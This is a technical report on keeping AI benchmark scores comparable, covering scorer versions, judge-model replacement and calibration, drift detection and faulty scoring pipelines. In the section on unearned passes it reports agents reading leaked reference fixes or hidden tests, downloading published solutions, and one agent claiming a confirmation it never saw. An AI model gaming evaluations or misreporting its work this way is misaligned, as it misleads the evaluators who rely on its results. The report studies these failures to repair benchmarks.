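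The scores differed in 24 cases: 9 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 15 on DROP-800 (reading comprehension), and none on MATH-500. The team traced the differences to intermediate files that different versions of the scorer had produced. They then recalculated all their reported results with the single script.

A mismatch in 0.02% of cases would hardly change an average, but the team had to rescore everything to learn that it was so small. If one version of the scorer had scored all of one model's replies and another had scored the rest, a change in the scorer would have looked like a difference between models. With a version label on each score, as in *EMRB*, the team would have seen the mixture immediately, provided that somebody had updated the label when the scorer changed.

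### What the official guidance asks for

In the United States, the main document on this subject is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft offers voluntary practices for testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. They cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI systems. NIST said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

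The International Network's guide takes three design principles from this draft: comparability, external validity and cost control. Comparability is the most relevant to scoring policies. The International Network says that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for the outputs they compare. It allows more freedom in how they generate those outputs, because one prompt may not get the best performance from every model. The guide also refers readers to the NIST draft for more detail on labelling versions, dividing code into interchangeable modules and documenting it.

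NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version as of October 2026, and the International Network's July guide still links to the initial draft. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the NIST centre that wrote the draft has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so a final version may appear under the new name.

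European guidance is worded more strongly. As the International Network notes, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their model evaluations are reproducible and internally and externally valid. A developer could support that claim by publishing the scoring policy and giving an outside evaluator the run records to rescore. The International Network's guide calls for most of the necessary materials, but under its definition of a patch as a bug fix, no one has to say whether the fix changed a score.

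## Are scores still comparable after the scoring rules or the judge change?

Suppose an evaluator tested one system in March and its successor in September, and changed the scoring policy in between. The published scores are 62% and 66%. Because the evaluator kept both sets of run records, they can apply both policies to both systems:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| March system | 62% | 65% |
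| September system | 64% | 66% |

The published rise of 4 points includes the effect of the new rules. When both models are scored under the same rules, whether old or new, the successor leads by only 1 or 2 points.

Rescoring can separate the two effects because only $p$ changed. It doesn't help if the change would have altered the run records themselves:

| What changed | Can rescoring bridge it? | What the evaluator needs |
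|---|---|---|
| Extraction, tolerance, answer key or aggregation | Yes | The stored records |
| The judge | Yes, if one judge can grade both sets of outputs | The stored outputs and a judge that still answers |
| Test items removed | Yes | The records for the items that remain |
| Test items added | Only for the items in both versions | New runs of the old system on the added items |
| Prompts or scaffold | No | New runs of the old system on everything |

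Claude Opus 4.5's two SWE-bench Pro scores belong in the last row because they came from different scaffolds. The prompts and the model's actions differed between the two tests, so no scoring rule can convert one set of records into the other.

### METR's two revisions of its time horizons

METR revised its time horizons twice in early 2026. The first revision, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for recent models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

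But METR found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. A model that never attempted the new tasks has no records for them, so its old horizon isn't fully comparable with a new one. METR could run the old model on the new tasks, or compare models only on the tasks they share, which would leave out the new long tasks.

The March correction was easier to apply to old results. METR calculates the horizon from a fitted curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve's regularization, which penalizes extreme parameter values. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The mistake was in $g_p$, the step from verdicts to metric, so no model had to attempt a task again.

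A 20% cut is small compared with those confidence intervals, but it can still distort comparisons. Suppose the correction lowers a model's horizon from 10 hours to 8, and METR then measures a newer model at 12 hours. The newer model's horizon is 20% longer than the old figure but 50% longer than the corrected one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately and links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can redo the calculation. But the March correction doesn't seem to have its own version number, so anyone who quotes a "1.1" figure should also give its date.

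Some future changes would be just as easy to apply. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the other 26. If it later timed someone on one of those 26 and got 12 hours instead of an estimated 9, it could recalculate every model's horizon from the stored verdicts.

### Three ways a new judge can differ from the old one

A replacement judge can grade stored outputs, but its marks may not mean the same as the old judge's. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, an October preprint, distinguish three kinds of change. Suppose an old judge and three possible replacements mark the same four texts:

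| Text | Old judge | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Judge X has a different origin, or zero point. It gives every text one mark less, and adding 1 restores the old marks.

Judge Y puts the texts in a different order, so no conversion that preserves order can restore the old marks. Restoring them would mean turning Judge Y's 3s into 4s and its 4s into 3s. A lookup table could do this for these four texts, but the next text that both judges gave a 4 would come out as a 3.

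Judge Z has lost its resolution. Every text gets a 3, so nobody can recover any differences from its marks.

Zhang and Yang express this in a formula for the mark that judge version $v$ gives to text $x$:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of the text on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ determine how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ converts the result to the marking scale. A change in $b_v$ moves the origin, a change in the balance of the weights can alter the order, and a nearly flat $g_v$ destroys the resolution. (This $g_v$ is unrelated to $g_p$.)

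Suppose proposal A gets 4 for soundness and 1 for novelty, and proposal B gets 2 for soundness and 4 for novelty. A judge that weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 gives A 3.1 and B 2.6. A judge that weights them equally gives A 2.5 and B 3.0, so B ranks higher.

The preprint proves that if the new weights aren't a multiple of the old ones, and the texts vary enough, some pairs must swap places. The proof relies on a change to a text that doesn't affect the old judge's mark. For example, if the old weights are 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, a text that loses 0.3 for soundness and gains 0.7 for novelty keeps the same mark, because −0.21 and +0.21 cancel out. Under equal weights, its mark rises by 0.2. Repeating this change can therefore lift the text past a competitor in the new ranking without affecting its place in the old one.

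### Five judge replacements

Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of several judges mark the same machine-learning research proposals, adapted from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. Forty-eight of the proposals were anchors, fixed items that every judge marks so that evaluators can compare the judges. Twelve anchors were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were chosen without regard to quality. All the judges except the DeepSeek pair also marked a larger pool.

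| Replacement | Change in average mark (standard deviations) | Separation of sound from flawed anchors | Agreement on order (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly no change | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.73 stricter | 3.52 → 3.11 | 0.66 |
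| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | 1.78 → 2.12 | 0.73 |

Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree. It's 1 if every pair of items is in the same order in both and −1 if every pair is reversed. The rankings from the old judge and Judge Y put five of the six pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Three of the five replacement judges were clearly more lenient and one was clearly stricter, which contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Five replacements are too few to show which direction is more common.

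Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same mark, so its scores on this task barely separated them. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read a few comments would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in marks, and the same model did not have this problem when it marked computer code. The failure therefore came from the combination of model, prompt and task, so evaluators have to check a new judge on the kind of work it will grade.

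The preprint reports that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed when Mistral Small 3.2 became the judge, but a later analysis in the same preprint implies about 34%. So many proposals are tied that the result may depend mostly on how the software breaks ties. The 93% figure is much better evidence of failure.

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that reviewers rated lowest, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on those they rated highest, by 0.43. Zhang and Yang take this reversal as a sign that the judges order the proposals differently, but a judge that kept the same order and spread its marks more widely would also mark weak work lower and strong work higher. Two other results are stronger evidence that the order differs. The best straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in the differences between the two versions' marks. The τ between the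 versions was also only 0.51, compared with 0.70 for Gemma 3 and 0.82 for Gemma 4 when each marked the pool twice.

Giving both versions the same background facts about each proposal barely changed the gap between them. Irrelevant facts had at least as much effect, which suggests that the format of the added text mattered more than its content. But the facts came from a model, and Zhang and Yang did not test evidence written by experts.

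### When to calibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose that evaluators have both judges mark a set of anchors before the switch, which takes about 200 calls, and then ask three questions in order:

1. **Has the new judge lost its resolution?** If more than half of its marks are identical, or the separation between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30, the evaluator should withhold it.
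2. **Has the order changed?** If the two judges agree with each other on the order less than either agrees with itself, the evaluator should rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. **Has only the origin moved?** If the judges disagree about more than 10% of the anchors at the pass mark, the evaluator should calibrate, which means fitting a conversion between the two scales.

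Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention and wrote them down formally after seeing much of the data. They also apply the second rule inconsistently. The τ between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 was 0.61, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 for repeated marking by each model. The τ between the GPT models on the anchors was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated marking. Under the second rule, the evaluator should rescore in both cases, but Zhang and Yang treat both pairs as suitable for calibration. Their blind tests on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs used the thresholds for separation and the pass mark, but not the threshold for order.

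Whether calibration is enough depends on what the score is for. It can be enough for an average or a pass rate, but a ranking needs rescoring if the order has changed. In the GPT results, the two versions made different pass/fail decisions for 33% of the pool, and calibration reduced this to 19%. Calibration didn't change the top 30%, because the conversion preserved the order of the scores.

If rescoring everything is impractical, rescoring part of the pool can help. In a simulation with the Qwen pair, Zhang and Yang compared the top 30% of proposals under several methods with the top 30% after full rescoring. The match, measured by $F_1$, was 0.78 without calibration and 0.83 with it. It reached 0.90 to 0.94 when the new judge scored 80 to 150 proposals and a statistical model estimated the remaining scores.

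Calibration can also make the scores worse. Gemma 3 had given the 24 anchors used for fitting only marks from 6 to 8, which left little to fit a line to. The fitted conversion was

$$\text{new mark} = 2.5 \times \text{old mark} - 11.67.$$

The correction turns an 8 into 8.3 and a 6 into 3.3, but a 4 into −1.7. On the other proposals, it increased the average gap between the two versions from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The anchors therefore have to cover the whole range of marks the evaluator wants to convert.

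Zhang and Yang estimate that about 24 anchors are enough for a judge that works normally, if they include known good and bad work. With eight anchors chosen at random, 62% of draws made it impossible to compare the two groups. A result near a threshold needs a larger check, since the GPT pair disagreed at the pass mark on only 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the pool.

### Are newer judges more accurate?

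A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge, so switching to one may not justify losing comparability with earlier scores. The July 2026 preprint *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, as judges on four sets of human-labelled examples.

Accuracy improved reliably only from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, and only on two of the four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons between two answers, it rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. Between neighbouring MiniMax releases, accuracy on the three datasets of paired answers differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. No judge was best on every dataset.

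These results provide little evidence about whether the judges' verdicts are interchangeable. If two judges each choose the better answer 85% of the time but make different errors, they can disagree on up to 30% of the pairs. An evaluator therefore has to compare their verdicts item by item, even if the judges are equally accurate.

### A judge that disappeared during a study

The evaluator can compare two judges only while both are available. The August 2026 essay study *LLM Judges as Raters* used twelve judges, including Claude Sonnet 4. Between the Portuguese and English parts, the provider restricted that model as "legacy", and the study could no longer query it. Its Portuguese marks remained usable, but the English part had only eleven judges.

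To check whether the judges had changed, the study had each one mark the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, at the day boundary and at the end. In one of these checks, Claude Sonnet 4 failed on all 12 essays because the service refused the requests. This shows that a judge can become unavailable at short notice, but it is a weak test of the method because refused requests are easy to notice. The check essays are more useful for detecting changes in a model's marking when its name stays the same.

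The study also compared five pairs of older and newer judges on 977 Brazilian practice essays, marked out of 1,000:

| Replacement | Change in average mark | Change in weighted kappa against human marks (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
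| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in the average mark were larger than chance would explain. Weighted kappa also clearly changed in four cases, and the Llama result was inconclusive. The study was therefore wrong to predict "silent drift", in which a judge becomes stricter or more lenient while its kappa stays practically the same.

Evaluators might not always notice such changes. Claude Opus's kappa changed by at most 0.021, which most people would overlook. Correlation, another common measure of agreement, ignores the general level of the marks, so it can miss even a large change. Claude Sonnet's correlation with human marks rose from 0.51 to 0.53 while its average mark fell by 133 points. The replacement models also had new names, so the study doesn't show how often providers change a judge without renaming it.

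Having both versions mark the same essays was a better check. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point Opus change took about 100 essays. The difference between the two versions' marks varied across essays, with standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average difference is therefore 11 to 23 points, about the size of the Opus change.

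On average, calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline. In any one application, the corrected difference would usually be within 13 points of zero. Marks for single essays improved much less. Their typical error, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 points to 160 with a simple offset and 154 with a straight-line conversion.

Pass-or-fail decisions also stayed poor after calibration. With Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed despite passing under the human marks. Calibration reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. An evaluator could use the calibrated marks to track a group's average, but not to decide whether a particular student passes.

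### Did the system drift, or the judge?

Companies also use judges to monitor live products, and they may not know when a judge has changed. If the average score of a chatbot's replies falls, the chatbot may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. In the June preprint *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart.

The evaluator sets aside anchor items with human marks and records the judge's average gap from those marks. During monitoring, the current judge regularly marks a randomly chosen anchor again, such as after every fifth reply. Changes in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so a shift in the gap suggests that the judge has changed.

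Let $y$ be the judge's mark for an anchor and $h$ the human mark, both between 0 and 1. Li puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the judge and the human agree. Let $\tilde q_0$ be the average before monitoring. The test for a stricter judge works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after every anchor by

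$$1 + \lambda(\tilde q_0 - \tilde g),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. Suppose that $\tilde q_0$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1, and the judge starts giving every anchor 0.2 less than the human mark. Then $\tilde g$ is 0.4 and the stake grows by 10% each time. It passes 100 after 49 anchors, or 245 replies if the judge marks one anchor for every five. Real marks vary, so the stake would rise less steadily.

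If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake doesn't grow on average. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. Testing five marking criteria in both directions takes ten series of bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. This limit holds however long the evaluator monitors the product and however often they check the results.

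An ordinary significance test has no such protection if the evaluator repeats it after every observation. Li tried this on data in which nothing had changed, and the test produced a false alarm in 75% of runs on a dataset of chatbot replies and 67% of runs on a dataset of summaries.

A separate betting test, the product test, checks for a fall in the product's quality. If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a waiting period of $W$ items after the product test does, the verdict is "judge". If only the product test has raised an alarm by the end of that period, the verdict is "system".

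Li's proof limits one kind of mistake. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most 10% with the settings above. There's no fixed limit on the opposite mistake, in which the method blames the system for a change in the judge. A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the two tests are in a race. If $\tau_\text{sys}$ and $\tau_\text{anc}$ are the times of the product and anchor alarms, the probability of this mistake is

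$$P(\tau_\text{sys} + W < \tau_\text{anc}).$$

Li claims in the preprint's conclusion that the 10% limit also covers this mistake, but the proofs don't establish that. In one experiment on the chatbot data, Li used 50 anchors, marked one after every 20 replies, and artificially lowered the judge's marks. The method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one marked after every five replies, it never made this mistake.

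Li also ran a more realistic test by giving the judge a stricter prompt. In half of the runs, the product got worse as well. With the larger anchor set, the method attributed the change to the system alone in 29 of 120 runs when $W$ was 50 and in 10 when it was 300. On the summaries, these figures were 5 and 0. A longer wait gives the anchors more time to reveal the judge change, but it delays any "system" verdict.

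In another test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and marked slightly more leniently. The larger anchor set detected the change in all 60 runs on the chatbot data and 50 of 60 on the summaries, while the smaller one detected it in only 4 of 60 on each. The method never flagged the system when only the judge had changed, but that's partly because the product test responds only to falling scores.

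The method rests on several assumptions:

- The human marks must still represent the right standard. If the company changes what it means by a helpful reply, it needs new marks for the anchors.
- The anchors must reveal the judge's change. If the judge became stricter only about computer code, a set with few coding items could miss it.
- The starting gap must be the judge's true average. Li treats it as exact because the scores are stored, but many judges give different marks on repeated readings. A small error in the starting gap could eventually cause a false alarm, so evaluators should average several readings for each anchor.

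A "judge" verdict also doesn't mean the product is fine. If the judge and the product have both changed, the method reports only the judge's change, since a changed judge can't provide reliable evidence about the product. The evaluator then has to recalibrate or replace the judge before checking the product again.

### Keeping the old judge or adopting a better one

The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to pin the judge, which means using the same dated version for every system. This works best with an open-weight model, because the evaluator can store a copy. The provider of a hosted model can still withdraw the version or change the software that runs it.

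A pinned judge may also become less suitable as the systems improve. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for search systems. Researchers often validate a judge on the systems that were leading when the test collection was built, then assume it will recognize better systems later. But a judge that can tell a poor answer from a decent one may not be able to tell a good answer from an excellent one. Its scores would then remain comparable from year to year but not reflect the progress the evaluator wants to measure.

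An evaluator who refuses to switch judges could miss out on a better one. Of the six open-weight judges that Zhang and Yang tested, Gemma 4 agreed best with the human reviewers' soundness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. It also changed the order of the proposals more than Qwen 3.6 did. Some of the disagreement between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 is therefore probably an improvement, and converting Gemma 4's marks to match Gemma 3's would remove some of that improvement.

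For a short project, such as comparing five systems over a month, pinning is usually right. For a leaderboard that runs for years, the evaluator will probably have to change judges, and it's better to prepare while the old judge still works, so that both judges can mark the same anchors and the current systems' outputs. If the new judge agrees more closely with human marks, the evaluator can rescore the stored outputs with it and publish the old and new scores side by side.

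The overlap matters even more if the replacement comes from another company. When Zhang and Yang treated pairs of judges from different model families as replacements, the average mark differed by up to 1.6 standard deviations. The median τ was 0.30, lower than for any of the five replacements above except Mistral's.

If the old judge becomes unavailable before the overlap, the new one can still score the stored outputs. If the outputs are gone too, the evaluator can roughly calibrate averages using any anchors that both humans and the old judge scored. Without those anchors, the evaluator has no basis for converting the old scores and should start a new series.

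## Which faults in a scoring pipeline produce wrong scores, and which tests find them?

A fault in a scoring pipeline can give credit for work the system didn't do, deny credit for correct work, or produce a score that nobody can trace to a run record and a scoring policy. Evaluators can find undeserved credit by checking the passes and wrongly denied credit by checking the failures, but they can find an untraceable score only by trying to recompute it.

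A fault doesn't always make a score wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 tasks from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work. In 24 of them, an agent could have earned credit without the skill the task was meant to test. One task was to write a fast program to join two tables, and the expected results were stored where the agent could read them. The agent wrote a genuine program anyway, so it earned its score. The preprint's abstract overstates the finding by presenting the 24 tasks as evidence of cheating as well as of faults, since the agent never took the shortcut in some of them.

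### Credit for work not done

The simplest case in that preprint comes from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long agent tasks. One task asked for a summary of a book chapter, but the agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The evaluation code checked the empty submission and flagged it as invalid, but still gave it full marks.

This happened because the scorer didn't use the result of the pipeline's working validity check, not because of anything the agent did. Making the score depend on the check would fix the fault, since an invalid submission then couldn't earn marks. Shao and colleagues measure the damage as the score awarded minus the score the same task would have received without the fault. Here the difference is 1.00, the largest possible.

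This gap could be calculated in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. These are selected cases, not averages for whole benchmarks. The smallest gap comes from a set of research questions whose source papers agents could sometimes find online. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The preprint attributes the whole difference to access to the paper, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

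A scorer can also grade a state that the agent didn't produce. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scorer determines the correct final state by replaying the reference solution in the agent's own environment, and never undoes the changes the replay makes. If the harness scores an attempt after the session has ended, the scorer reads the state left by the reference solution instead of the agent's. Replaying the reference solution in a separate copy of the environment would avoid this.

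In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks for **unearned passes**, in which the run satisfied the scorer without properly doing the task. Some unearned passes involve no cheating. One agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. Another opened a web page, received only the introduction to a list, and claimed to have confirmed that an artwork was number 17 on it.

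Their preprint counts an unearned pass as a violation only if the record shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this bore on the grade. The method has four steps:

1. Code scans each passing run for warning signs, such as contact with outside websites or with files that affect grading.
2. A judge model reads the run, the submission and the scorer's output, and labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation.
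3. A second judge challenges the label. If the first judge accepted the pass, the second tries to find a violation. If the first rejected it, the second tests the evidence.
4. If the two disagree, another model decides. This changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

The evidence that the labels are right is fairly weak. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, because one label was so common that they would often have agreed by chance. The judges matched the human label on all 31 runs where the researchers agreed on the exact category. Those were presumably the clearer cases, so the judges' accuracy on disputed ones is unknown.

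On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation rose steeply and then fell:

| Model | Passed tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

Many of these violations relied on a copy of the reference fix that the benchmark had left in the program's version history. The later fall may be due to the models or to the test conditions, because access to that history and to the internet varied between configurations.

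The denominator also changed, because the table counts only passed tasks and a model that stops taking a shortcut may fail the task. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations in 24, or 67%. The change of tasks therefore explains only about 7 points of the fall in violation rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On four of the benchmarks, repeated rounds of repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

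### Why a repair needs fresh runs

Luo and colleagues followed three tasks from two benchmarks through repair and retesting. In the first task, the identifier of the reference fix also appeared in a settings field that the evaluation software never used. Deleting it there would have looked like a repair but changed nothing, so the team had to remove the fix from the environment where the agent worked.

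The second task asked agents to reconstruct an industrial robot from supplied files, but three models instead downloaded a published description. They had found it in different places, so blocking one address wouldn't have been enough, and the repair cut off outside network access. Each of the three models then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine passed, and that attempt, by Claude Fable 5, was legitimate, which showed that an agent could still solve the repaired task.

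The third task shows why replaying an old run isn't enough to test a repair. An early repair blocked the route that a recorded run had used, so the replay failed as intended. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the team removed that copy, they ran another round of attempts, in which one passed legitimately and none accessed the protected material.

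A few clean attempts are weak evidence that no route exists. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a route, there is a 29% chance that eight attempts will all miss it. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the agents and number of attempts they tested.

### Correct work that got no credit

The best-known examples of wrongly denied credit come from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

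| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the task never mentions |
| The tests check for something the task didn't request | 18.8% | The task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover 362 of the tasks.

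If no system could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best system had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the program's release notes. A test that rejects correct fixes can therefore also favor a system trained on the answer.

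OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two separate reviews covered only the flagged tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), while panels of five engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

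Systems can pass broken tasks. The best score OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so by their count that system passed at least 56 broken ones, and by the engineers' count at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. It's therefore fairer to remove broken tasks for every system than to count failures on them as passes.

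Similar faults affect agents that operate websites and desktop software. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures:

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
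| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. WebArena rejected a correct list of book recommendations. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. The samples for each benchmark are small, so WorkArena's true error rate could be as high as about 14% even though none of its sampled failures were wrong.

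Two judge models labelled all 150 runs. People then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. No person reviewed the other 46, on which the models agreed.

The more failures a system has, the more these errors change its score. Suppose a system succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks and the audit's rates apply. Of its 60 recorded failures, about 6.4 would actually be successes and 2.8 would be broken tasks. Counting the successes as correct and removing the broken tasks raises its score from 40% to about 48%. A system with 90 successes would rise only to 91.5%, so the scorer would exaggerate the gap between the two systems by about 6 points.

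That calculation assumes all the passes are right, which Dong and colleagues didn't check. Luo and colleagues reviewed only passes, so their review doesn't show how many failures were wrong. The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the overall score. If 6 of a system's 60 passes should have been failures and 6 of its 40 failures should have been passes, its 60% score is accurate even though 12 verdicts are wrong. Those verdicts would still mislead anyone who uses them individually, for example to decide which tasks are hard.

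*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that blocking an unsafe action can be the correct outcome, which a scorer that tracks only task completion will count as a failure. The fault in that case is in the ground truth, so improving the matching code will not fix it.

### Scores that nobody can trace

A score is traceable if someone can identify the run records and policy used to compute it, and can then recompute it. An untraceable score may be right, but nobody can check it by recomputing it.

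The evidence released for a run may not be enough to decide whether the verdict was right, as was the case for 5 of the 150 failures in the computer-use audit. The audit sampled only runs with published reasoning, actions and screenshots, so the proportion is probably higher for benchmarks that publish less.

In other cases the missing part is the policy. The same audit recorded only the family name of one of its judge models, Claude Sonnet, and not the exact version. The stored labels are still usable, but nobody can be sure of repeating that half of the labelling with the same model. The mixed scorer versions that Lai and colleagues found in their own files had a similar cause. Nobody seems to have measured how common untraceable scores are.

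Publishing software can prevent this by rejecting any score that lacks an identifier for its records or its policy, much as *EMRB* rejects stale scores.

### A test set for the scorer

An evaluator can test a scorer by giving it submissions whose correct results are known in advance. Suppose a task asks for 100 records from a public database and a short report on how the agent collected them. The test set might look like this:

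| Submission | Expected result | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, marked as invalid | The scorer gives credit without work |
| The reference solution | Full marks | The task, environment or answer key is broken |
| The correct records in another accepted format | Full marks | The parser or the tests are too narrow |
| 100 invented records with a tidy report | 0 | The scorer relies on the self-report |
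| The 100 correct records with a report that says 80 | Full marks for the records | The scorer relies on the self-report |
| Stored records from an earlier evaluation, under the same policy | The same verdict on every item | The scorer, judge or a library has changed |

**Empty submissions.** *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of image analysis in biology, runs two versions of the empty-submission test on every task. One submits an empty folder, and the other submits only a report describing a complete analysis. The second correctly earns an outcome score of zero, and it also tests whether a good description can raise the score. The test is worth running on every item because a fault may affect only a few. It would probably have exposed the Inspect bug that gave full marks when normalisation deleted the whole target.

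The expected result includes a status as well as a number. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed common format for benchmarks, stores a score of zero for a valid answer that is completely wrong and no score for an invalid output, although it counts the invalid output as zero in the average. An evaluator can then search for attempts that have an invalid status but still earned marks, a fault that occurred in WildClawBench.

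Some tasks need a different expected result. If a customer asks for a refund that company policy forbids, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state, so the scorer needs other evidence, such as whether the agent told the customer about the policy.

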